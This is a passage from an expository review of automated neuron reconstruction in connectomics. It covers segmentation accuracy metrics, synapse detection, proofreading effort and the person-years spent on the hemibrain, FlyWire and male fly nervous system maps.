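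Both methods are still in use. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (2026) describes an affinity network with the same extra training, and *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025) describes flood-filling networks trained on light-microscope images. But the accuracy figures from 2016 to 2019 are out of date, because newer versions have replaced those networks, and systems such as PATHFINDER now do part of the proofreading.

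### Why voxel accuracy misleads

Counting correct voxels, the obvious way to score a segmentation, is a poor measure of how accurately it captures the wiring. In a test block of 100 million voxels, a hole ten voxels wide in one membrane affects one voxel in ten million, yet it can merge two neurons and ruin the map of both. A network that draws every membrane one voxel too thick gets millions of voxels wrong without breaking a single connection.

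Errors per millimetre of neurite, the rate used for human tracers, better indicates how much work is left for proofreaders. But it weights all errors equally, even though a break near the tip of an axon cuts off fewer synapses than one near the cell body.

Expected run length takes the position of each error into account. Choose a point at random on the true neurons and measure how far the correctly traced piece around it extends. The expected run length is the average over all such points. If splits divide a total length *L* into pieces of lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, then

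expected run length = (ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² + …) / *L*.

The lengths are squared because a random point is more likely to fall on a long piece. A piece that is merged with another neuron counts as zero. Three axons, each 1 millimetre long and with a single error, show the difference:

- A split in the middle gives (0.5² + 0.5²) / 1 = 0.5 millimetres.
- A split 0.1 millimetres from the tip gives (0.9² + 0.1²) / 1 = 0.82 millimetres.
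- A merge with another neuron gives 0.

All three have one error per millimetre. The measure penalises merges heavily, and Sheridan and colleagues object that it can exaggerate their severity. Attaching a stray fragment to a large, otherwise perfect neuron reduces the whole neuron's score to zero, while merging two small fragments lowers the score very little, although a proofreader would probably need the same time to fix either. They proposed instead counting the corrections a proofreader would have to make, but that count was too slow to compute for anything but small blocks.

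Expected run length also depends on the size of the block, since no run can be longer than the piece of neuron inside the block. A score from a small block therefore cannot be used in place of one from a large block.

### The "superhuman" result of 2017

SNEMI3D was a public competition to segment a small block of mouse cortex. The organisers supplied one labelled stack of 100 sections for training and scored entries on another of the same size. Each stack measured about 6 by 6 by 3 micrometres, roughly a ten-millionth of a cubic millimetre.

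The score was the Rand error, which is calculated from two fractions over pairs of voxels. The first is the fraction of pairs joined by the software that truly belong to the same neuron. The second is the fraction of all true same-neuron pairs that the software joined. The Rand error is 1 minus the harmonic mean of the two fractions, so a perfect segmentation scores 0.

Lee, Zung and colleagues (2017), in *Superhuman Accuracy on the SNEMI3D Connectomics Challenge*, reached a Rand error of 0.026. The organisers' figure for human accuracy was 0.060, which the best earlier entry had narrowly missed. The winning affinity network's advantage came partly from using all three dimensions of the image throughout and partly from two changes to the training. It did not come from size, since the network had 1.5 million weights and one of its rivals had 35 million.

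One change was to misalign, blank out and blur sections in the training images, so that the network learned to cope with such defects. The other was to make the network also predict affinities between voxels up to 27 voxels apart. The group discarded these extra predictions afterwards, but learning to make them improved the ones it kept. Agglomeration by mean affinity helped weak networks much more than strong ones, cutting the variation of information from 0.94 to 0.57 for the group's plainest network but only from 0.53 to 0.51 for its best.

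The group concluded that the competition had become obsolete, but did not claim that the problem was solved. The human figure came from the disagreement between two people, and people differ greatly in skill. An expert who could rotate the reconstructed neurons in three dimensions still easily found mistakes in the winning entry.

Later tests on larger blocks supported that caution. For *AxonEM Dataset*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021) had experts correct more than 18,000 axon pieces in two 30-micrometre cubes of cortex, one from a mouse and one from a human. The team then ran a close copy of the winning affinity method on both cubes and on the SNEMI3D block. The table gives the expected run length for axons.

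| Block | Volume (µm³) | Perfect score (µm) | Affinity network (µm) | Share of perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNEMI3D, mouse | 110 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 93% |
| AxonEM, mouse | 27,000 | 43.6 | 38.5 | 88% |
| AxonEM, human | 27,000 | 28.5 | 18.5 | 65% |

Wei and colleagues also tested a flood-filling network, which reached only 22% of the perfect score for the mouse cube and 34% for the human one. These figures are weak evidence of how well flood-filling works, because the group had to leave out the steps that suppress merges and rejoin fragments.

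Part of the decline occurs because a longer stretch of neuron gives a network more chances to make an error. If errors occur independently at a rate of *e* per millimetre, the chance that a stretch of length *L* contains none is exp(−*eL*). At a hypothetical rate of 5 per millimetre, 96% of stretches 9 micrometres long would be free of errors, but fewer than 1% of stretches 1 millimetre long would be. The same network therefore appears nearly perfect when tested on a small block but poor when tested on a whole neuron.

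Image defects explain much of the rest. The SNEMI3D block was unusually clean. In the adult fly images, 0.17% of sections were missing. At that rate, a block of 100 sections would usually be complete, but a stack 1 millimetre deep would lack about 40. Another fly project lost 7.6% of its sections. In their 2019 review, Lee and colleagues described a pyramidal neuron from mouse visual cortex that had been reconstructed automatically. They readily found four splits and six merges, and six of these ten errors came from image defects. Knife marks were especially harmful because a nick in the blade damages the same spot in section after section, and even experts struggle to trace neurons through the damage.

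### Flood-filling in the songbird brain

In 2018, Januszewski and colleagues tested their full system on a much larger volume in *High-precision automated reconstruction of neurons with flood-filling networks*. They used a block of zebra finch brain measuring about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, some 9,000 times the size of the SNEMI3D block. People had labelled only about 200 cubic micrometres of it, one part in 5,000, to train the network.

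To measure accuracy, the team compared the output with 50 neurons that people had traced by hand, 97 millimetres in all. The network made four merge errors. Its expected run length was 1.1 millimetres, about ten times that of competing methods on the same tissue.

This was the strongest evidence of the decade that software could follow neurites over useful distances. But the images were favourable, because the microscope photographed the face of the block as a knife shaved it away. This avoids most of the lost, folded and misaligned sections common with other methods.

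The 1.1-millimetre figure also depends heavily on how it is measured. When Sheridan and colleagues cropped the same volume and scored a segmentation from the same flood-filling system, they got an expected run length of 16.7 micrometres, about 66 times lower. Cropping cuts the test neurons into shorter pieces, and a single merge error can still reduce a long piece's score to zero. Sheridan and colleagues advised against comparing expected run lengths between volumes of different sizes.

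### People and software share the work in mouse cortex

None of these tests measured how many hours of work the software saved. Motta, Berning and colleagues (2019) came closer in *Dense connectomic reconstruction in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex*. They belonged to Helmstaedter's group, which had built flight mode, and now used it only where the software was likely to be wrong.

The block of mouse cortex measured about 62 by 95 by 93 micrometres, or roughly 0.0005 cubic millimetres. The software divided it into pieces, predicted which touching pieces belonged together, and classified the pieces as axons, dendrites, glia (the brain's supporting cells) or spine heads (the tips of tiny stalks on dendrites, where many of their synapses form). It automatically attached 59% of the spine heads to their dendrites.

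The software then listed the places where a piece of axon stopped in the middle of the tissue. A student started at each loose end, facing along the axon, and flew onwards to find the continuation. The software also looked for X-shaped crossings, which usually mean that two axons have merged. Students flew from each arm of the crossing towards the centre to see which arms belonged together. An average task covered 5.5 micrometres and took 29 seconds, including loading time.

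The group reconstructed 2.69 metres of neurite with 87 students and 3,981 hours of work, a rate of 0.68 millimetres per hour. To estimate the remaining errors, they checked ten randomly chosen axons and found 12.8 errors per millimetre, though this figure is only approximate because the sample was small. Wei and colleagues thought the error rate was too high for the reconstruction to serve as a standard for testing other software.

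Motta and colleagues calculated that they had worked about 10 times as fast as an earlier dense reconstruction in the fly larva, 20 times as fast as one in the mouse retina and 25 times as fast as one in mouse cortex. Not all of this gain came from machine learning. In the retinal tests of 2011, reducing errors to 12 per millimetre took five tracers per neurite and 30 hours of work per millimetre. At that rate, 2.69 metres would take about 80,000 hours, 20 times what the group spent. In flight mode, one pass over the same length would take about 1,600 hours and five passes about 8,000, only twice what the group spent.

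By this estimate, the better display sped up tracing by a factor of ten and automation by a factor of two. Automation probably contributed more than that, because a fifth of the length was in the short necks of spines, which are slow to trace one by one. The comparison also assumes that tracers make as many mistakes in cortex as in retina.

Even at this pace, a cubic millimetre of cortex would take about 4,000 person-years.

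### Tracing the fly with and without segments

In 2019, Li and colleagues measured the speedup directly, on a single set of images, in *Automated reconstruction of a serial-section EM Drosophila brain*.

Li and colleagues used images of the complete adult fly brain from Bock's group, which contain about 50 trillion voxels of neuropil. The sections were aligned well enough for people, who can compensate for small jumps, but not for a network. The team therefore realigned the sections within small blocks before running a flood-filling network over the whole brain. They tuned the process to avoid merges, so most of the remaining errors were splits.

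A tracer could then build a neuron from ready-made fragments instead of placing markers all the way along it. *Distinct subpopulations of mechanosensory chordotonal organ neurons elicit grooming* describes an experienced tracer who was studying the neurons that make a fly clean its antennae. The labour of manual tracing limited how many neurons could be included, so the tracer switched to the segmentation for further neurons and joined fragments by hand wherever the network had wrongly split a neuron.

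Li and colleagues compared how long tracing took with the segments and by hand. Sheridan and colleagues report that the segments made tracing 5.4 to 11.6 times as fast.

The manual baseline for these images comes from Zheng and colleagues (2018). In *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, they timed the tracing of 114 projection neurons, which carry smell signals deeper into the brain, and 15 Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn. The tracing software logged every edit, and the group counted only active work, leaving out pauses of three minutes or more.

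| | Neurons | Hours in total | Hours per neuron | Average length (mm) | Speed (mm per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection neurons | 114 | 1,272 | 11.2 | 1.35 | 0.12 |
| Kenyon cells | 15 | 166 | 11.1 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

The 11.2 hours per neuron that later authors cite for tracing by hand comes from the projection neurons. It includes proofreading, so it is fairer to compare with automated methods than the time for a single pass. If Li's factors applied to these cells, a projection neuron would take between one and two hours. In the table, a millimetre of Kenyon cell took 70% longer than a millimetre of projection neuron, so the choice of neurons could change a speedup by that much.

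The same factors would reduce the manual baseline for the whole brain from 850 person-years to between 73 and 157. FlyWire took 33 person-years. The further reduction, by a factor of two to five, came from later changes to the segmentation, the proofreading tools and the organisation of the work, along with any difference in how thoroughly people followed the twigs. The 2019 segmentation alone barely reached the low end of the 10- to 100-fold reduction that Schlegel and colleagues had thought necessary.

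## 2014 to 2026: finding synapses automatically

Tracing gives the shape of each neuron but not its connections. While tracing was slow, marking the synapses by hand added little to the total time. Better segmentation made tracing faster, and Huang, Scheffer and Plaza (2018), in *Fully-Automatic Synapse Prediction and Validation on a Large Data Set*, estimated that marking synapses now took half or more of the effort of reconstructing fly brain tissue. Even perfect tracing software could then at most have doubled the speed of the whole job.

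A wiring map has to identify synapses, because neurons that touch are not always connected. Huang and colleagues tried predicting connections from contact alone in fly tissue where people had already marked the synapses. Among strong connections, this method missed about half of the real ones and added about as many false ones.

### What a synapse looks like

In mouse cortex, the vesicles and dark membrane that mark a synapse usually lie where a swelling on an axon meets a spine on a dendrite. Each synapse normally has one sender and one receiver, so identifying the partners is fairly easy once the software has found the synapse.

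In the fly, a dark T-shaped structure called a T-bar marks the sending side of a synapse, and several receivers crowd around it. The hemibrain, a map of about half of the fly's central brain, contains 9.5 million T-bars and 64 million receiving sites, or 6.7 per T-bar, according to *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*. The receiving sites have no such distinctive structure. *Annotating Synapses in Large EM Datasets* (Plaza, Parag and colleagues, 2014) notes that following a receiver can mean tracing through tissue only 15 to 20 nanometres thick, and that some neurites beside a T-bar receive nothing from it.

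Mouse cortex is harder in other ways. Its synapses vary more in size, and the dark membrane can be faint, depending on the type of synapse and the quality of the stain. *Automated Synapse Detection Method for Cerebellar Connectomics* (Park, Gim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cleft hardly shows when voxels are wider than about 10 nanometres. Synapses are also sparser, at less than one per cubic micrometre compared with 7.4 in the fly. A detector must therefore search at least seven times as much tissue for each synapse it finds, which creates more chances for false alarms.

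### From a dark patch to a connection

Most detectors first look for candidate sites and then work out which neurons they connect. The method of Huang and colleagues for the fly works as follows:

1. People mark the centre of each T-bar in a few small training blocks with a single point. The group used only 325 T-bars.
2. A U-Net learns to give high scores to voxels near such a point and low scores to all others.
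3. On new tissue, the software smooths the scores and keeps the peaks, discarding any peak too close to a stronger one. Each remaining peak is a candidate T-bar.
4. The software lists every segment within a set distance of the candidate. A small network then scores each segment as a possible receiver, using measurements such as the size and darkness of the membrane between the two.

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software counts a candidate as a synapse. Recall is the share of real synapses that the software finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Suppose a block holds 1,000 synapses. With a low threshold, the software might find 900 of them along with 900 false ones, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 50%. With a higher threshold, it might find 700 along with 100 false ones, for a recall of 70% and a precision of 87.5%. The F-score,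 the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.64 in the first case and 0.78 in the second.

The lower threshold can still be the better choice if people will check the results. Plaza and colleagues ran their T-bar detector at about 90% recall and 50% precision because proofreaders could quickly delete a false candidate but would probably never look where the software had found nothing. If nobody will check the results, it makes more sense to balance false detections against missed ones.

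### The detectors behind the large maps

The hemibrain team started from Huang's method. The first network wrongly labeled other dark structures, such as certain large vesicles, as T-bars, so the team trained a second network to remove these errors and a third to find more synapses in regions where recall was low. They then ran an independent detector over the same tissue, added its high-confidence detections, and dropped synapses that both systems scored with low confidence. Precision and recall varied by region and were higher for T-bars than for complete synapses. Human proofreaders typically reach about 0.9 on both measures for T-bars and 0.8 for receiving sites.

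*Automatic Detection of Synaptic Partners in a Whole-Brain Drosophila EM Dataset* (Buhmann, Sheridan and colleagues, 2021) describes a network, applied to the whole adult fly brain, that marks each receiving site and predicts an arrow from there to the sending site. One arrow per receiver is enough because a receiver nearly always has one sender, while a T-bar has many receivers. The method finds the pairs without segmentation, so the synapses don't have to be detected again when proofreaders correct the neurons.

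The training data came from three small cubes of a single region, the calyx, with 1,965 synapses in all. The best network had a precision of 72% and a recall of 77% on 540 synapses kept out of training, for an F-score of 0.74. The group ran a smaller network over the whole brain because it did as well as the best one when a segmentation was used to filter out duplicates. Its F-score was 0.73 in the calyx but only 0.59 in the protocerebral bridge, a region far from the training cubes. Two human annotators also disagreed on some synapses. Their F-scores against each other were 0.79, 0.83 and 0.73 on three test cubes, where the software scored 0.70, 0.73 and 0.73.

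*New Synapse Detection in the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* attributes errors on neurons with dark interiors and on synapses between two axons partly to a shortage of training examples. The researchers trained new networks, and FlyWire's *What's New?* lists updated synapse predictions for the brain in the third quarter of 2025. Applying a detector to another animal also runs into a shortage of training examples. *Towards Generalized Synapse Detection Across Invertebrate Species* (2025) offers a simpler network trained only on point annotations, along with a benchmark of 16 volumes from adult and larval flies and a tiny wasp.

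In mouse cortex, assigning synaptic partners is nearly a solved problem. In *Synaptic Partner Assignment Using Attentional Voxel Association Networks*, Turner, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a network to label the sending and receiving cells in an image around a synapse, with the cleft already marked. It identified both partners correctly for all 163 synapses in the test set. To find harder cases, the group compared it with another method on 1,000 synapses from a larger volume, then examined those where the two disagreed and an equal number that the cleft detector had missed. In these 162 cases, the network made three mistakes and the other method made four.

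Most of the remaining errors came from finding the clefts. An early detector by Kreshuk, Koethe and colleagues (2014), described in *Automated Detection of Synapses in Serial Section Transmission Electron Microscopy Image Stacks*, missed 12% of 238 synapses in mouse visual cortex, with 7% false detections. Later methods did better where they could use local anatomy. Park and colleagues reached an F-score of 0.955 on 508 synapses in the mouse cerebellum, partly by ruling out contacts between cell types that never form synapses with each other.

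### How long it would take by hand

Buhmann and colleagues calculated that marking 250 million fly synapses at 5 seconds each would take 40 years of nonstop work. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 174 person-years.

Five seconds is also optimistic. The hemibrain team assumed that a trained person could check 1,000 connections a day, or one every 29 seconds, and estimated that checking their whole volume would take more than 230 working years. The best measured rate comes from Plaza and colleagues, whose four to six proofreaders took six months to annotate 56,621 T-bars and 336,735 receivers. If they worked full-time, each receiver took 43 to 64 seconds, even though software proposed the T-bars.

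The table applies these rates to the 130 million synapses in FlyWire's map and to about 523 million in the cubic-millimetre map of mouse visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) rounds the mouse figure to half a billion.

| Seconds per synapse | Fly, 130 million (person-years) | Mouse, 523 million (person-years) |
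|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 360 |
| 29 | 520 | 2,100 |
| 43 to 64 | 770 to 1,160 | 3,100 to 4,700 |

The mouse figures are rough because all three rates come from work on flies. They could also be far too low for a search that starts from scratch. Staffler, Berning and colleagues (2017) estimated in *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* that manual search in mouse cortex takes about 0.1 hours per cubic micrometre, or 50,000 person-years for a cubic millimetre. Tracing every neurite once in flight mode would take about 2,600 person-years. In practice, annotators would avoid most of this searching by marking synapses as they followed each axon.

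Buhmann's network processed the whole fly brain in three days on 80 graphics processors. FlyWire's proofreaders still needed 33 person-years to correct the neurons, but nobody checked the synapses one by one. Synapse detection is more fully automated than tracing because each error matters less, not because it is more accurate. A single split in a traced neuron can remove thousands of its synapses, while a missed synapse lowers one count by one, so projects can tolerate many such misses. Checking every synapse would also take more work than FlyWire's entire proofreading effort, even at 5 seconds each, and the checkers would often disagree.

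Projects filter the detections. Buhmann's network produced 244 million candidate pairs. The group's filters remove synapses from a neuron to itself, and where several detections join the same two neurons within 250 nanometres, they keep only the best one. Another filter uses a score for how clearly the cleft shows. To test how well that score separates real synapses from false ones, a human annotator reviewed 4,306 detections, about one for every 30,000 synapses in the final map.

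### What the remaining errors do to weak connections

FlyWire's analyses count two neurons as connected only if the map has at least five synapses between them. False detections tend to be scattered, so they rarely produce five synapses between the same two cells. With this threshold, Buhmann and colleagues classified 92% to 96% of connections correctly in the two regions they tested.

The threshold also removes real connections. If the software finds each synapse with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a connection with *n* synapses passes is

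P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from 5 to *n*.

Buhmann's test measured a recall of 77%, so *p* would be 0.77 if every detected synapse counted towards a connection. But only 44.7% of receiving sides belong to proofread neurons, and the rest, on loose twigs, don't count. Multiplying 0.77 by 0.447 gives a *p* of about 0.34.

| Real synapses | Passes, detection errors only | Passes, with loose twigs as well |
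|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99% | 23% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 86% |

The last column is only illustrative, because a twig usually carries several synapses, which are gained or lost together. Still, unattached twigs cause more error here than the detector does. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* models the loss by scaling up synapse counts according to how complete each region is. In the left calyx, where 52.5% of receiving sides are attached, every count rises by a factor of 1.9. Scaling improves the average but cannot show which weak connections are missing.

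Many weak connections are probably real. *A resource for the Drosophila antennal lobe* reports 3,822 single-synapse connections in a small fly circuit that people annotated by hand. A second person checked them and rejected only 58.

In mouse cortex, requiring a minimum number of synapses per connection gives less protection against errors. Staffler and colleagues calculated that finding 65% of synapses would be enough to find 97% of connections, but this assumes that connected cells usually share several synapses. Merge errors also create false connections with many synapses. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* describes a search for pairs of excitatory neurons joined by four or more synapses. The raw map had more than 10,000 such pairs, and automated proofreading identified about 97% of them as merge errors. Raising the minimum would have kept many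 of these false connections and removed real ones.

### Reading the neurotransmitter

A synapse can excite or inhibit the receiving neuron, depending largely on the chemical it releases, called a neurotransmitter. Human annotators cannot reliably identify the neurotransmitter from electron microscope images of a fly. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to identify it from a cube of image 640 nanometres wide around each sending site. The labels came from 3,025 neurons whose neurotransmitters were known from earlier experiments.

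The network predicted which of six transmitters each synapse releases, and was right for 87% of synapses in neurons left out of its training data. Each neuron is thought to release mainly one of the six, so the group assigned each neuron the transmitter predicted most often across its synapses, which was correct for 94% of neurons. Accuracy was 91% for known cell types across the whole brain. On the hemibrain, the predictions were correct for 78% of synapses and 91% of neurons.

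If errors were independent, a majority vote across 31 synapses, each classified correctly 87% of the time, would mislabel fewer than one neuron in a million. In practice, 6% of neurons were mislabelled, so the network must misread some neurons consistently. For example, it labelled Kenyon cells as releasing dopamine when they release acetylcholine, and it identified only 33% of the known serotonin cell types. More synapses per neuron would not fix such errors, although more varied training data might.

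People cannot do this task from the images, so there is no manual baseline. The alternative is a laboratory procedure that can take weeks per cell type and had covered only about 700 of the central brain's 7,000 types. At two weeks each, doing the rest one after another would take about 240 years.

### Tools and models for checking synapses

Researchers who study a particular circuit may still want to check its synapses. *SynAnno* (Lauenburg, Troidl and colleagues) describes a tool that leads a proofreader along one neuron, branch by branch, and shows its detected synapses in a grid. The proofreader flags doubtful ones, sorts them by type of error, and redraws them or reverses their direction where necessary. The tool also prompts the proofreader to look for missed synapses in each part of the neuron. Seven experts worked faster with it, but it is meant for chosen neurons. H01, a map of human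 cortex, has about 150 million synapses, far too many to check this way.

A general-purpose AI model might take over the checking. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, tested 21 vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Each question showed one section about 2 micrometres wide and asked either whether a marked spot was a synapse or which of two marked neurites was the sender. They also tested some of the models on correcting neurons. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on each of the two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%.

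| Best result (%) | Fly, is it a synapse? | Fly, which is the sender? | Mouse, is it a synapse? | Mouse, which is the sender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 73.6 | 77.2 | 60.9 | 66.6 |
| Four examples | 81.8 | 83.2 | 64.4 | 66.9 |
| After fine-tuning | 85.5 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Small specialist network | 85.6 | 82.6 | 96.4 | 95.6 |

Without examples, most of the open models were no better than chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored best at naming the sender in the fly, but it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored only 59.7% at recognising fly synapses. Fine-tuning made the largest difference in the mouse, where the group had 9,000 training questions, against 416 for the fly. Even then, small image networks, which cost less to run, did about as well or better on three of the four tasks.

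A checker with 85.5% accuracy would improve a fly map only slightly. Of 1,000 detections at Buhmann's precision of 72%, 720 are real synapses and 280 are false. If the checker were equally accurate on both, it would remove 239 of the false detections but also 104 of the real ones. Precision would rise to 94%, recall would fall from 77% to 66%, and the F-score would rise from 0.74 to 0.77. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the false examples in the test were random spots well away from any synapse, which are easier to reject than a detector's false positives, which look like synapses.

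## 2018 to 2026: whole fly brains

Three teams used automatic segmentation to map all or part of an adult fly's brain. The hemibrain, published in 2020, took about 50 person-years of proofreading. FlyWire, published in 2024, took about 33, and a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, published in 2026, took about 44. FlyWire gives the best measure of the speedup because other people had already traced neurons by hand in the same images.

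### The hemibrain

The hemibrain team, from Janelia and Google, used an ion beam to mill the brain of a female fly as they imaged it. The beam degrades the images if the sample is too thick, so the team first cut the brain into 37 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick, with a heated diamond knife. Each cut destroyed only about 30 nanometres of tissue, so people could still follow neurites from one slab to the next. Two microscopes then imaged 13 of the slabs with voxels 8 nanometres on each side, producing 26 trillion voxels.

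The team trained flood-filling networks on about five billion labelled voxels from two slabs. The networks did poorly on the other slabs, whose images looked different. To avoid labelling more tissue, the team trained one network to make those images look like the training images and a second to tell the two apart. The first network improved until the second could no longer do so, and the flood-filling networks then worked on all 13 slabs.

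The first segmentation had an expected run length of 163 micrometres, and 0.25% of the neurite length lay in pieces that contained a merge error. Agglomeration raised the run length to 585 micrometres but raised the share with merge errors to 27.6%. Earlier projects had avoided accepting more merge errors to get longer runs, but the hemibrain team had a faster tool for repairing them. A proofreader marked points that belonged to different neurons, and the program divided the piece again in real time.

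The proofreaders removed the large merges first, then joined the biggest pieces into recognisable neurons. Finally, they attached loose fragments, starting with those that would change the wiring most. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* puts the work at more than 50 person-years over about two calendar years. The result has about 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses between them.

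The map is uneven because the team focused on regions of special interest. In the stalk of the mushroom body, a centre for learning, 85% of synapses have both partners on traced neurons, compared with only 19% in the lateral horn, which also handles smells.

### FlyWire's images and editing system

FlyWire began with images from Davi Bock's group, which by 2018 had cut a fly brain into 7,050 sections and taken 21 million pictures of them, according to Smithsonian magazine. The voxels measure 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres, five times as thick as the hemibrain's. The hemibrain team had cited the thick sections and frequent defects of such images as reasons to use slower ion-beam microscopy.

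Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung at Princeton thought that better software could make up for flaws in the images. Their group realigned the sections with a neural network, segmented them with an affinity network, and joined the fragments by mean affinity. This took less computing than flood-filling. MRC LMB's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* reports that the result contained millions of errors.

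To correct them, many people had to edit the same segmentation at once. The project's preprint, *FlyWire*, describes a system that runs in a web browser and stores the segmentation as a graph, a network of points and links. The system works as follows:

1. Each point in the graph stands for a small fragment of tissue. A link between two touching fragments means that they belong to the same neuron, and it carries the affinity network's score. A neuron is a set of fragments that the links hold together.
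2. To repair a split, the proofreader clicks on both pieces, and the system adds a link between them.
3. To repair a merge, the proofreader places markers on the two neurons. The computer then removes the links with the lowest total score that will separate the markers.
4. The system stores the graph in blocks, one for each small region of the brain. An edit changes the records for the blocks it touches and a few summary records, but no voxels, so people can edit different neurons at the same time.

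Suppose fragments 1, 2 and 3 belong to neuron A, and fragments 4, 5 and 6 belong to neuron B. The software has wrongly linked 3 to 4 with a score of 0.45 and 2 to 5 with a score of 0.35. Every correct link scores more than 0.9. A proofreader marks fragments 1 and 6 as belonging to different neurons, and the computer separates them by removing the set of links with the lowest total score. The two false links add up to 0.80, less than the score of any single correct link, so the computer removes the false ones. If a false contact is broad and scores highly, the computer may cut in the wrong place, and the proofreader has to add more markers.

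The system keeps every edit, so a researcher can analyse the map as it stood on a given day while others continue correcting it. *CAVE*, a paper on the platform that FlyWire uses, reports more than 4 million edits by over 500 people across several projects.

### Who corrected the map, and what they corrected

Some of FlyWire's proofreaders were scientists at fly laboratories, who corrected the neurons they wanted to study. Others were volunteers from Eyewire, an online game whose players trace neurons in the mouse retina and other tissue. FlyWire invited the game's top 100 players to try the new system. But professionals did most of the proofreading. They worked in teams at Princeton and Cambridge, which included staff from two companies, SixEleven in the Philippines and ariadne.ai in Switzerland.

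New proofreaders practised on a copy of the data and had to pass a test before they could edit the real map. The professionals practised on an average of more than 200 cells each, and trainers compared their test cells with correct versions. More than 200 people made over 100 edits each.

The proofreaders concentrated on each neuron's backbone, the thicker branches that contain microtubules (the cell's internal scaffolding). They added the fine twigs only when they came across them or when a scientist wanted them. The professional teams first corrected every piece in the central brain that contained a cell nucleus. They then worked through the remaining pieces in order of synapse count, down to 100, and finally corrected smaller pieces that had at least one connection of 15 or more synapses.

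The early neurons needed far more edits than the later ones. Eckstein and colleagues report that 100 people made 1,366,543 edits to build 27,706 neurons between 2019 and 2022, or 49 per neuron. The finished map took 3,013,513 edits, which leaves about 15 for each of the other 111,549 neurons. Many of the later neurons were probably small cells in the optic lobes, the fly's visual centres, where a neuron has about a third as much neurite as one in the central brain.

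To check accuracy, experts reviewed 3,106 pieces that seemed likely to contain errors and 826 randomly chosen neurons from the central brain, without knowing which were which. For the random neurons, the versions before and after review agreed with an average F-score of 99.2% by volume. This is a lenient test of the wiring because thick branches make up much of a neuron's volume. A reconstructed neuron could be missing many twigs and their synapses and still score highly.

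Attaching the missing twigs would be slow. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that raising the share of attached receiving sides from 44.7% to 50% would require proofreading more than 700,000 additional fragments. At FlyWire's average time per edit, this would take about 8 person-years, equal to a quarter of the effort already spent. They concluded that large improvements would have to come from better images and better automatic reconstruction.

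### How FlyWire arrived at 33 person-years

Nobody kept a complete record of the hours, because the proofreaders worked in many places and often mixed proofreading with research. Instead, Dorkenwald and colleagues timed 29,135 proofreading tasks and calculated an average of 79 seconds per edit. Multiplying by the number of edits gives

3,013,513 × 79 seconds ≈ 66,000 hours ≈ 33 person-years.

The 79 seconds is the average of two figures, one from all the timed tasks and one from tasks with one to five edits. The latter took longer per edit because the proofreader still had to inspect the whole piece. The group weighted the two figures equally because the two kinds of task were about equally common. But tasks with many edits account for most of the edits, so the true total may be lower than 33. On the other hand, a count based on edits could miss time spent on pieces that needed no correction,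 and it leaves out the proofreaders' training.

Reports of the calendar time differ as well. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* reports that proofreading took about five years. Murthy says in Princeton Engineering's *Mapping an entire (fly) brain* that correcting all the errors took about two years. The longer figure probably includes the early years, when laboratories mostly corrected neurons for their own studies. Over five years, 33 person-years averages out to fewer than seven people working full-time.

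### The male central nervous system

The third map covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, with the neck between them intact. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Janelia group and its partners made it. Seven ion-beam microscopes ran for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels at the same 8-nanometre resolution as the hemibrain. Flood-filling networks then segmented the images.

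The team completed the right side of the brain first, then the left side, then the nerve cord. In each stage, proofreaders attached cell bodies to their neurites, split the large merges and traced the main branches. They then answered yes-or-no questions about whether neighbouring pieces belonged together, and followed loose fragments until they reached a neuron. In some regions they also compared whole neurons of the same type, which made missing branches easier to spot.

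Twenty-nine proofreaders spent three years on the map, which has 166,691 neurons. Berg and colleagues estimate from the proofreaders' edit logs and task records that the work took 44 person-years. An automatic method for attaching fragments saved about four more. *Cell* published the map in September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, and adds that verifying and annotating a fly map still takes years of human effort.

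### Hours per neuron

The three maps differ in what they count as a neuron and in how completely they cover each one. The edges of the imaged block cut off many of the hemibrain's neurons. FlyWire and the male map include sensory neurons whose cell bodies lie outside the tissue, so only part of each axon needed correction. All three maps leave most twigs unattached to their neurons. The best common measure of completeness is the share of detected synapses that connect two traced neurons.

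| | Hemibrain | FlyWire | Male nervous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | About half the central brain | Whole brain | Brain and nerve cord |
| Voxel size (nm) | 8 × 8 × 8 | 4 × 4 × 40 | 8 × 8 × 8 |
| Segmentation | Flood-filling | Affinity network | Flood-filling |
| Neurons | 25,000 | 139,255 | 166,691 |
| Synapses between traced neurons | 20 million | 54.5 million | 125 million |
| Share of detected synapses | 31% | 42% | 40% |
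| Calendar time for proofreading | 2 years | About 5 years | 3 years |
| Proofreading (person-years) | 50 | 33 | 44 |
| Hours per neuron | 4.0 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Hours per 1,000 synapses | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

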